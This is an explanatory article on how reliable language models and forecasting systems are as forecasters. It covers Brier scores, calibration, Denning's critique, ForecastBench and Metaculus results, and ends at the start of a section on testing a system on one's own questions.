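# Language Models as Forecasters: How Reliable They Are and What Their Users Must Verify

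## What a forecast from a language model is, and why its reliability is disputed

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers a request by producing one likely piece of text after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People sometimes ask them about the future, such as whether a supplier will go bankrupt, a central bank will cut its rate, or fuel will cost more by winter. The answer is often a percentage, and some people act on it.

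The reliability of forecasts from language models is disputed. *Forecasting*, an opinion article by Peter Denning that *Communications of the ACM* posted on 24 November 2025, advised readers to avoid language models for any job that requires reliable prediction. Denning is a computer scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School and a past president of the ACM, a professional society for computing. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems built on language models had become statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters (people whose measured record places them among the most accurate forecasters). Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* contests this claim because the human scores in the comparison date from 2024. Denning was writing about language models in general,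 while the Institute tested forecasting systems in which a language model is one of several components. Someone who gets a percentage from a chatbot needs to know whether a language model or such a system produced it.

### How a model arrives at a percentage

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the program then picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, in *Communications of the ACM*, raises the question of whether this kind of text prediction extends to reasoning in novel situations. When a user asks for the chance that fuel prices will rise, the model produces an answer such as "45%" in the same way, token by token. It may first write out a calculation based on a count of past price rises, but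 nothing in the process guarantees this.

One answer therefore has two probabilities. The first is the number in the text, which researchers call a verbalized probability. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives "30%" and "80%" as examples. The second is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens themselves. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) measured both. For the verbalized probability, the researchers had the model answer yes or no and rate the likelihood from 1 to 10, then rescaled the rating to 0–1. For the token probability, they averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer. A high token probability means only that the wording was a likely continuation, so a model can produce the words "45%" with near certainty. Chatbot users normally see only the verbalized probability.

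That number depends on how the model is asked. The Prophet Arena test scores models on questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so that the price serves as a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) explains that the default prompt simply asks for the probability that the market will resolve to Yes. The researchers also tried a shorter prompt, a longer one, one rewritten by another model, and an average over all of them. In a further variant, they asked separately for the chance of Yes and the chance of No, then averaged the Yes figure with one minus the No figure. If a model gives 45% for a price rise and 61% for no price rise, the two add up to 106%, which breaks the laws of probability (statisticians call this incoherence), and the averaged estimate is 42%.

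Some prompts also forbid the model to decline to answer. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) prints a prompt saying that the model must return a number between 0 and 1 "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and, as a last resort, should use the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. This suits an experiment, which needs an answer to every question, but it means that someone reading a single answer can't treat the presence of a number as evidence that the model had much basis for it.

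A language model may give a different number when asked the same question twice, because the program usually picks tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how far it strays from the most likely token. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out that most chat interfaces neither show this setting nor let users change it, and the defaults differ between providers. The effect on forecasts varies. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers asked a model for a forecast to go with each of 6,075 survey responses, three times with identical input. About 96% of the variance was between responses, and the rest was between repeated calls. This is reassuring about forecasts in bulk but less so about any single forecast, because that share is high whenever the cases differ greatly, and a shift of a few points can still move a forecast across an important threshold.

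### What a forecasting system adds

A forecasting system combines one or more language models with search, instructions and a rule for merging several estimates. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. A model researches the question in ten independent runs. In each run, it writes search queries, reads the results, writes new queries based on them, and ends with a probability and its reasoning. Another run, the "supervisor", looks for points where the ten disagree, such as the right base rate, and searches for material that would settle them. If the supervisor assigns high confidence to a revised probability, the system uses that figure; otherwise it uses the plain average of the ten.

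The last part is a formula that moves forecasts away from 50%. Alur and colleagues found that raw forecasts are too close to 50%, so an event with a real chance of 85% might get 60%. The formula multiplies the log odds of the forecast, log(p / (1 − p)), by the square root of 3, which turns 70% into about 81% and 45% into about 41%. If a forecast starts on the wrong side of 50%, the formula moves it further in the wrong direction.

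Cassi AI's system, which led the Institute's ranking in July 2026, is built similarly. It generates sub-questions and queries, filters the results for relevance and recency, collects forecasts from several models, and passes the reasoning to another model, which gives the final figure.

One reason to run the same question ten times is that a system's forecast can vary between runs. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, followed five runs of his own search-based system on one question. All five started at 50% but soon diverged because different queries turned up different evidence, and the standard deviation between them was 0.20. With that spread, it would not be unusual for one run to give 25% and another 65%. The average spread across his prediction-market questions was smaller, at 0.094 for one model and 0.030 once the system kept structured notes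 of its evidence and current probability. In that comparison, the prompt also included the market price, which would tend to keep the forecasts close together.

Alur and colleagues report that the supervisor brought a real gain over the plain average, but Murphy found that a version of the same idea did worse in preliminary tests.

### Accuracy, calibration and truthfulness

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so any useful forecaster must score below 0.25 over a mixed set of questions. Murphy reports his results on the Brier Index, which is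 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better on this scale, and constant 50% forecasts score 50.

If an event's real chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. The second term comes from chance, and no skill can reduce it. For an event with a real chance of 45%, it is 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from one outcome about whether a forecast of 45% was good, and a fair judgement needs many forecasts.

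Squaring also explains why averaging helps. Suppose two runs give 30% and 60%. If the event happens, they score 0.49 and 0.16, a mean of 0.325, while a single forecast of 45% scores 0.3025. If it does not happen, the mean score is 0.225 and the 45% forecast scores 0.2025. The averaged forecast's score is lower by 0.0225 either way. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run of the Bridgewater system scored 0.1182, the mean of ten runs 0.1140, and the complete system 0.1076. Averaging reduces scatter but leaves any error that all the estimates share. Using several different models may not remove that shared error. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites work showing that forecasts from the leading models can be highly correlated.

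Search made a much larger difference in a trial on live markets. On 64 questions that had since closed, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. The score without search is worse than the system would have got by answering 50% to every question. The sample is small, but the gap is very wide. A chatbot that answers from its training data alone has the same disadvantage as the system without search.

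A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events it puts at 70% should happen. Calibration differs from accuracy. To see how, suppose three forecasters each answer the same 100 questions, and 50 of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% on every question | 0.25 | Yes |
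| Ben | 90% on 50 questions (45 happen), 10% on the rest (5 happen) | 0.09 | Yes |
| Carla | 70% on the 50 events that happen, 30% on the 50 that do not | 0.09 | No |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless. Carla always leans in the right direction but not far enough, so a correction like Bridgewater's would improve her score. Models can also be too confident. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) asked a small forecasting model 296 questions that require an answer in words, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. The stated probability averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of the answers were right. As the temperature rose, the model's runs agreed with each other less (the share giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%), but the stated probability hardly changed.

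Truthfulness applies to the statements that a model presents as facts, and researchers call a plausible but false one a hallucination. A forecast of 45% cannot be false in this sense, whichever way the fuel price goes, but the text around it can be, for instance if it cites a refinery closure that never happened. The number might still be about right, by luck or because the base rate alone would have led to it. A model could also list only true facts and still give a probability that is far too high or too low.

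### A fuel purchase

How good a probability has to be depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose the manager of a delivery company can pay 30,000 now to fix the price of next winter's fuel. She cannot get the 30,000 back, whether or not the price rises. If she does not pay, the company faces an extra cost of 100,000 if the price rises and none if it doesn't.

Let p be the probability of a rise. Paying costs 30,000. Not paying costs 100,000 if the rise happens, or p × 100,000 on average, so paying is worthwhile when p is above 0.30. In general, paying is worthwhile when p exceeds C / L, where C is the cost of protection and L is the loss it prevents. Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. It assumes that the payment removes the whole risk and that the manager cares about average cost. If a loss of 100,000 would bankrupt the company, she might sensibly pay at a lower probability.

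She asks a chatbot, and the answer is 45%. If that is right, not paying would cost her 45,000 on average, so she should fix the price. But suppose that prices rise in only 25% of the cases in which the model's answer is 45%. Then not paying would cost 25,000 on average, and fixing the price would cost her 5,000 more than that. An error in the other direction would do her no harm, because she would also fix the price if the real chance were 65%. She has to find out whether the chance is above or below 30%.

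She can test the 45% in two ways, validation and verification. Validation measures a model's error by comparing many of its outputs with what happened. Here, she would collect its past answers to similar questions and count how often prices rose. Verification checks the facts and reasoning of a single output before anyone acts on it. She would look up whether the refinery really closed, and whether a closure of that size has moved prices before. A model with an excellent record can still give a bad answer, and one answer that passes every check is little evidence that the next will be right.

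### Denning's argument

Denning begins with how engineers validate models, using queueing networks as his example. A queueing network represents a computer system as a set of servers that jobs visit in turn. In the airline reservation system described in Denning's *Queueing Networks* (2008), for example, 1,000 agents share one large store of disks. The model uses the mean service time at each server, the number of visits a job makes to it, and the number of jobs in progress to calculate throughput, the rate at which the system completes jobs. Denning writes that extensive tests have shown the calculated throughput to be within 5% of the real one, which most engineers consider excellent.

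Using such a model to predict requires two further assumptions: that the model will still be valid in the future period, and that the analyst can project its inputs. Suppose that a company is replacing its servers. The service times can come from the hardware specifications, but someone has to estimate the visit counts under a workload that does not exist yet. If each job visits a disk five times for 4 milliseconds, it occupies the disk for 20 milliseconds, and the system can complete at most 50 jobs a second. If the real figure is six visits, the maximum falls by 17%, to about 42, and the model's tested accuracy of 5% does not account for this error. Denning says that this problem affects every validated model, and that only measuring the finished system shows how large the error was.

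From there his case against language models as forecasters runs as follows.

1. **Models earn trust through validation.** Those who are serious about prediction run a model many times, measure its error against the real phenomenon, and rely on it if the two are consistently close.
2. **A language model's outputs are too ill-defined to validate.** Validation needs a precise definition of the right output for each input. The main jobs of a language model are conversation, summary and the creation of new texts or images, and nobody has an agreed measure of when these are good. Developers hire people to score responses and adjust the model towards higher scores, but this guarantees nothing and adds the scorers' own biases.
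3. **Hallucination is inherent.** The model derives its output from the statistics of its training data, with no outside check of sense or truth. Denning puts hallucination rates under 5% in general use for most models and above 70% in some narrow domains such as law or science, without giving a source for either figure. He does not expect more data to help, since the largest models already contain most of what is on the Internet, and text from language models is contaminating the supply.
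4. **Language models do not reliably reach even truths that follow from the data.** His example is adding fractions with different denominators: the user points out the mistake, the model replies "Good catch!", and the next attempt is wrong as well. He allows that combining language models with logic machines may eventually solve this.
5. **The user therefore carries the burden.** If the outputs are not trustworthy as statements of fact, their use in forecasting is very limited. Users must treat the model as an error-prone tool, evaluate its responses before deciding anything, and expect others to hold them responsible for what they do.
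6. **Those who need reliable predictions should prefer plain neural networks where they can.** A neural network is a set of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Every language model contains one, but feeds each output word back in as input, which in Denning's view amplifies unlikely outcomes. Used without that feedback, a large enough network can approximate any continuous bounded function to within a known error, so engineers can validate it. He lists short-term weather prediction, chess, Go and protein folding as successes, and concedes that chaotic weather and image labelling fall outside the guarantee.

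Other researchers share part of the complaint. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), on language models in the social sciences, finds that these models lack the well-defined inputs and outputs of an ordinary machine-learning algorithm. It also warns that their fluent answers make it easy to forget the need for validation, but still argues enthusiastically for using them.

Denning gives two separate reasons for his conclusion, and a reader could reject either and keep the other. In steps 1 and 2, he argues that nobody can measure the error of a system whose correct output nobody can define. In steps 3 and 4, he argues that a system that gets present facts and simple deductions wrong deserves little trust about the future. He introduces this inference with the word "obviously" and does not argue for it further. He also states the conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. In the line under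 his title, he tells readers to avoid language models for jobs that require reliable prediction, while in his closing paragraph he says that adequate validation "seems unlikely" and tells those who use the models anyway to verify first. If the manager with 45% on her screen follows the stronger form, she has to get her probability from somewhere else. The weaker form lets her keep the 45% as a starting point if she establishes for herself whether the chance of a rise is above 30%.

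## Choosing the question and the system

The manager's question about fuel is easy to score because it has a yes-or-no answer, a published price will settle it, and she will know the outcome within months. Most public evidence on language models' forecasts comes from questions like this, and the best forecasting systems now answer them about as well as strong human forecasters. There is much less evidence about forecasts of events years away, of the effects of a decision, and in specialist fields. Where traders already put a price on an event, even the best systems add little to the forecast that the price implies.

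This evidence also bears on the second step of Denning's argument, that nobody can validate a language model because nobody can define its correct output. That is fair for summaries and poems but not for forecasts. A forecast question comes with a rule that fixes in advance what counts as a yes, so anyone with a few hundred forecasts and their outcomes can calculate a system's error.

### ForecastBench

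The Forecasting Research Institute releases new questions for its ForecastBench test every two weeks and scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two types of question. A program writes the dataset questions by filling in a template from a public data series, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and ask whether an event will happen. Entrants give one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. Nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are submitted, so a model cannot have learned them from its training data.

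In the first round, in July 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and the leading models only matched the median forecast from a survey of the public. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that the superforecasters' lead was down to 0.017 Brier points by January 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute based its July 2026 claim of parity on a significance test. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, 14% of the time. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the figure is below 5%, so the test doesn't show that superforecasters are better. This isn't enough to establish parity,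 because a test with limited data can miss a real difference.

Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the Institute considers a better test of judgement than dataset questions. A forecaster can do well on dataset questions by looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits a language model.

The models' lead looks wider on dataset questions, where 17 entries are above the superforecasters in the Institute's preliminary ranking. An entry appears there about ten days after it is submitted, when only its one-week forecasts can have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind entries ranked above the superforecasters in March, but that three had dropped back by April as more questions resolved. The Institute replies that, according to its own stability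 analysis, early rankings hold up well. With 17 entries ahead instead of four, only a large reversal would put the superforecasters back on top, but the lead so far is mostly in forecasting data one week ahead.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects to the human side of the comparison. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. In the trials that Good Judgment cites, teams consistently beat individuals. The human forecasters and the latest models also answered no questions in common, so the Institute has to adjust every score for question difficulty. The Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That round would provide newer human scores, but the superforecasters would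 still work largely alone unless the format changes.

Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions require much judgement. One is whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which can be settled with a climate database. Good Judgment's own clients bring it new geopolitical situations and problems with little data. This objection matters more to a government planning for a border conflict than to the fuel manager, whose question is much like those in the test.

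### The market price in the question

ForecastBench's market questions include the market's current price, so an entrant with no forecasting ability could appear skilled by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined how much ForecastBench entrants improve on the market price. ForecastBench's adjusted score for a market question is the squared error of the forecast minus the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a negative score means the forecast was more accurate than the market. On the 57 resolved market questions from the superforecasters' round, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's best entry scored −0.0220. Dominus tested all 527 forecasters with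 enough resolved questions and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better.

The correction is necessary because, at the usual significance level, about 2.5% of forecasters who are only as good as the market will test as better than it. By Dominus's count, about 90 of the 527 might be as good as the market, so chance alone should make roughly two of them look better. Exactly two did, Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two results should be read without the correction, since others had singled out both forecasters weeks before the analysis. On that reading, each has a real but small edge over the market. A reader who insists on the correction has to conclude that neither Cassi's entry nor the superforecasters have shown an edge.

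The test is slightly stricter than a comparison with the price that entrants saw, which is how Dominus presents it. The adjusted score uses a price ten days newer than the one in the question, and the newer price is more accurate (0.0767 against 0.0843 on 3,175 questions). Of the 273 entries on the published ranking, 69 beat the older price, though Dominus did not test how many of those leads could be due to luck.

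A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Cassi uses the price deliberately. When its forecast differs significantly from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. This helps someone who wants the most accurate number, but it makes the score a weaker guide to how the system would do on a question that no market covers.

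The Institute gave its baseline language models the same market questions with and without the market price. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, Dominus found a median of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored about 70.9. These models lacked the tools of the leading entries, so the figures don't carry over to a full forecasting system. They do suggest that a language model on its own does little better on such questions than always answering 50% when it isn't given the price.

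The *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on decisions by the US Federal Reserve. By Good Judgment's account, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and according to its written reasoning, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. This was a backtest, which is weaker evidence than a live contest because the outcome can leak into the system. Some live evidence points the other way, though it covers only one portfolio over one summer. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the company FutureSearch bets when its system's forecast differs from a prediction market's, and that its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September 2026.

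If traders already price the event she cares about, the manager should look at that price before she asks any model. She should also compare two systems only on the same ranking on the same day. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.

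### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a series of contests called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their record, answers the same questions as the bots in the same season. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 contest, in which the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots could not see those forecasts. The contest included a question on the average US price of petrol in April 2026, which is close to what the fuel manager wants to know.

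Metaculus ranks all the bots on questions that the professionals were not given and puts the top ten on the bot team, so a bot can't join the team through a lucky run on the questions that decide the contest. It then combines the ten bots' forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

For an event that happens, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b / h), where b is the bot team's probability and h is the human professionals' probability. If the bots gave 41% and the professionals 50%, the score is about −20. If the bots gave 49.9%, it is about −0.2. The average scores per question so far are as follows.

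| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points a question. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart in more than nine contests out of ten. This does not prove the two sides equal. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval on 99 shared questions ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have a modest advantage. The series does show that the large gap of 2025 has gone. In July 2026 Good Judgment could still cite the professionals' wins "by a large margin" against the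 claim of parity, but that was before the spring results came out in September.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. As of the summer results, they had not yet done so, and individual professionals remain hard to beat. Four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot in the summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

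The combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than that of the top ten. A score of −12.08 is roughly the penalty for giving 44% instead of 50% to something that happens. The weaker bots pulled the median away from the better forecasts, although averaging usually helps, as it did with the ten runs of the Bridgewater system. A company that buys a forecasting product should therefore not assume that the product performs as well as the ten bots Metaculus selected.

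### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. Other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It finished ahead of systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The cup result is weaker evidence than FutureEval's head-to-head comparison. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. There are also hundreds of them and few questions (about fifty, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*), so luck can strongly affect the rankings. Suppose that 100 entrants are equally skilled and that chance moves each one's average score by about 4 points in either direction (a standard error of 4). The top entrant will typically finish some 10 points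 above the average despite being no better than the rest. FutureEval limits this effect by choosing its bot team on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

Entrants also earn more cup points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, so a bot that answers every question on the first day has an advantage over a person with less time to forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much this can matter. One of Metaculus's own standard bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the lower half.

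Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares these tournament placings to exhibition results. The forecaster who wrote it works with the AI company Preseen, whose system came third in the spring cup, and so had good reason to present the placings as more important.

### Leading systems and ordinary chatbots

None of these contests measures how accurate a chatbot is when someone types in a question and takes the first answer. The closest comparison is a group of 65 bots that Metaculus itself entered in spring 2026. Each used a commercial or open model, and generally ran one internet search, followed a prompt of about 30 lines and averaged five forecasts. The best of them came 18th out of 173. In every earlier season at least one such bot had made the top ten, so purpose-built systems have been pulling ahead of these simpler ones.

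However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. xAI shared second place on ForecastBench in January with a very simple system. The company gave its model the question, web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight forecasts.

A model's settings also affect how well it forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models twice, once normally and once with more computation for reasoning before the answer, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's average score, which measures performance relative to the other Metaculus bots, rose from 4.56 to 11.32.

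A user with an ordinary subscription can copy much of this by picking a recent model, turning on search and extended reasoning, pasting in the exact rule that will settle the question, asking in several fresh conversations, and averaging the answers. This brings her close to the standard bots, which have a respectable record. Without search, the forecasts are much worse, as the Bridgewater trial showed. A specialised service need not be expensive either. Hindustan Times reports that a FutureSearch forecast costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes, while a panel of superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week.

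### Questions that depend on a condition or a decision

Many decisions call for a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given another, such as the probability that the fuel price rises if a refinery closes. It equals the probability of both events divided by the probability of the condition. If a model gives 20% for a closure and 15% for a closure together with a price rise, the conditional probability is 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%.

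Companies already sell conditional forecasts, but the evidence behind them is poor. According to Astral Codex Ten, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if the models had partly misunderstood the task. Experts at the Institute expected gradual improvement, thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters, and were preparing a new test. Cassi disagrees. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* reports that the company is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions. Buyers should ask for scored results rather than rely on a seller's confidence.

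Those results take time to collect, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, about 20 of every 100 forecasts can be scored.

A decision-maker often needs to know the effect of her own action, which is harder still to forecast. Suppose a company wants to know whether halving its orders would bankrupt a supplier, and it asks a model how likely bankruptcy is if the orders fall by half. The model may give a high probability because customers tend to cut orders when a supplier is already in trouble. That could be a good conditional forecast and still be a bad guide to what the cut itself would do. The fuel manager does not have this problem, because fixing her price has no effect on the market.

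In principle, a system can approach the causal question by adding the common causes to the conditions. It would compare the chance of bankruptcy with and without the cut among suppliers with the same debts, cash and sales. Ten yes-or-no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar. There are no studies of how well it works, and the method fails if the conditions leave out an important cause.

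The Institute plans to test causal forecasting on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see the effect directly, which they can't do with a real event such as a bankruptcy. Until results from such tests are available, a model's answer to "what happens if we do this?" is better treated as a list of considerations than as a measured probability.

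### Long-range and specialist questions, and AI progress

ForecastBench collects forecasts up to ten years ahead, but its first round was in July 2024. The three-year forecasts from that round come due in July 2027, so the current rankings include no three-year results. FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup work within seasons of about four months.

People forecast less accurately the further ahead they look. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Nobody yet knows whether the accuracy of AI systems declines at the same rate. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that human judgement is still better over periods of years, but he has no rigorous test to support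 this. A system's success in forecasting this summer's elections is almost no evidence that it can help a company decide whether to build a plant with a thirty-year life.

Specialist questions pose a different difficulty, because a general model may have the relevant documents and still weigh them badly. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) tests several methods of predicting whether announced company takeovers go through, using 404 large deals from 2025. It uses a version of the Brier score that gives completed and failed deals equal total weight. Without that weighting, a forecaster could score well by always predicting success, because about 84% of deals close.

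| Method | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Language model with further training on past deals | 0.151 |
| XGBoost, a statistical method that combines many decision trees | 0.186 |
| Probability derived from share prices, after recalibration | 0.199 |
| General frontier models with the same documents | 0.201 to 0.259 |

The weakest general model would have scored better by always answering 50%. The best scored about as well as the share prices but worse than XGBoost. The winning system was trained on 1,244 earlier deals, and its builders spent months with specialists deciding what information to give it. Halving the training set worsened its score by 0.026, which removed most of its lead over XGBoost. The builders ran the test themselves on past deals, although they took unusual care to keep later information out. The result supports using a language model to forecast takeovers if it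 has been trained and tested on them, but it doesn't support asking a chatbot.

Jajal and colleagues also criticise mixed-topic tests in general, because a single score for sports, politics and economics hides which topics a system forecasts badly. The same criticism applies to ForecastBench and FutureEval. A buyer should ask for a system's score on questions like her own, even if that score is based on far fewer questions.

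Astral Codex Ten writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize) within the year. Some experts don't find this record unusual. They reason that advances in AI are correlated, so the many misses between 2022 and 2026 may amount to one repeated mistake, which good forecasters should expect to make now and then. Others think the usual forecasting method fails in this field because it starts from how often something happened in the past and adjusts only a little.

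The forecasting contests offer a small example of the alternative, extending the trend. In January 2026 Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in ForecastBench scores and estimated that models would match superforecasters on dataset questions in June, on market questions in August and overall in November. The Institute dated the first match to May and reported the other two in July. Each estimate was somewhat late, but far closer than an assumption of little change would have been. Telling a model to assume that AI will progress quickly apparently doesn't help. According to the Institute's experts, the model then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

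### Neural networks and numerical series

Denning's own recommendation for reliable prediction is a plain neural network, without the feedback loop of a language model. He relies on a result called the universal approximation theorem. In its basic form, it concerns a continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, such as all combinations of ten inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. For any error ε above zero, there is a network with one layer of N units such that

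|f(x) − Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)| < ε for every x in K,

where the sum runs over the N units, σ is a fixed S-shaped curve, and the a, w and b are adjustable weights. In words, some network of this kind comes as close to the function as anyone likes, everywhere in the region.

The theorem guarantees that the right weights exist, but not that training will find them, and in its basic form it puts no limit on how many units the network needs. An engineer still has to measure a trained network's error on new data, as she would with a language model's forecasts, so the theorem doesn't make one easier to validate than the other. Mathematicians have proved similar theorems for transformers, the type of network inside today's language models.

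The theorem also does not cover anything outside the region. Suppose a network has learned the function x² almost perfectly from examples between 0 and 1. If it continues beyond 1 in a straight line with a slope of about 2, the slope it had reached there, it will give about 5 at x = 3 instead of 9. Fuel prices can leave the range of past data in the same way, for instance after a war closes a shipping route. The relationship itself may also change, which makes even a perfect fit to the old one useless. Finally, next winter's price is not a fixed function of anything the manager can measure today, so a network could at most learn the chance of a rise.

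The successes Denning cites, such as chess and protein folding, have fixed rules or physical laws and many examples to learn from. His advice is sound for such problems. The feedback loop he objects to distinguishes language models less than he suggests, because many ordinary numerical models also forecast several months ahead by using each month's prediction as input for the next.

Scepticism about language models is justified for numerical series. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, surveyed the research and found no established advantage for language models over specialised methods at extending a series of numbers. They cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems built around one left accuracy the same or improved it. Classical statistical models such as ARIMA, which predicts the next value from recent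 values and recent errors, remain strong and need very little computing power.

The best numerical method is not necessarily a neural network. The leading entries in M5, a large forecasting competition, relied heavily on boosted decision trees, the family that includes XGBoost. Another option is a dedicated time-series model, a neural network trained on many different series so that it can forecast a new one straight away.

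The live contests compared language models with people, so they don't show that a language model would beat ARIMA at forecasting figures such as the number of protests in Niger. Against people, language models do best on ForecastBench's dataset questions. In the spring FutureEval contest, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions but lost on the other types, though the sample was small.

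A language model becomes useful when the relevant information is not yet in the numerical data. Xu and colleagues give policy announcements, company filings and outbreak reports as examples. ARIMA cannot use an announcement that a refinery will close in November. The takeover study fits this pattern. Much of what decides a deal is in contracts and regulatory documents, and a trained language model beat XGBoost.

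The fuel manager can use both. A statistical model uses past prices to estimate the chance of a rise if nothing unusual happens, say 25%. She then asks a forecasting system with search what has happened that past prices can't reflect. If it returns 45% and attributes the difference to the refinery closure, she knows that the claim about the closure raises the forecast above her 30% threshold.

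## Testing a system before relying on it

The manager has an answer of 45% from a forecasting system with search, and the best systems of that kind now do about as well as skilled people in public contests. But she can't learn from a contest result how often fuel prices rise when this system answers 45%. She has to test it on questions like hers, and a useful test takes more questions than most people expect. Testing it on past questions is quicker but can make a poor system look excellent.

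### A trial on one's own questions

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the gold standard as asking a forecaster about events that are still open, waiting for the outcomes and then scoring the answers. For the fuel manager, this takes five steps.

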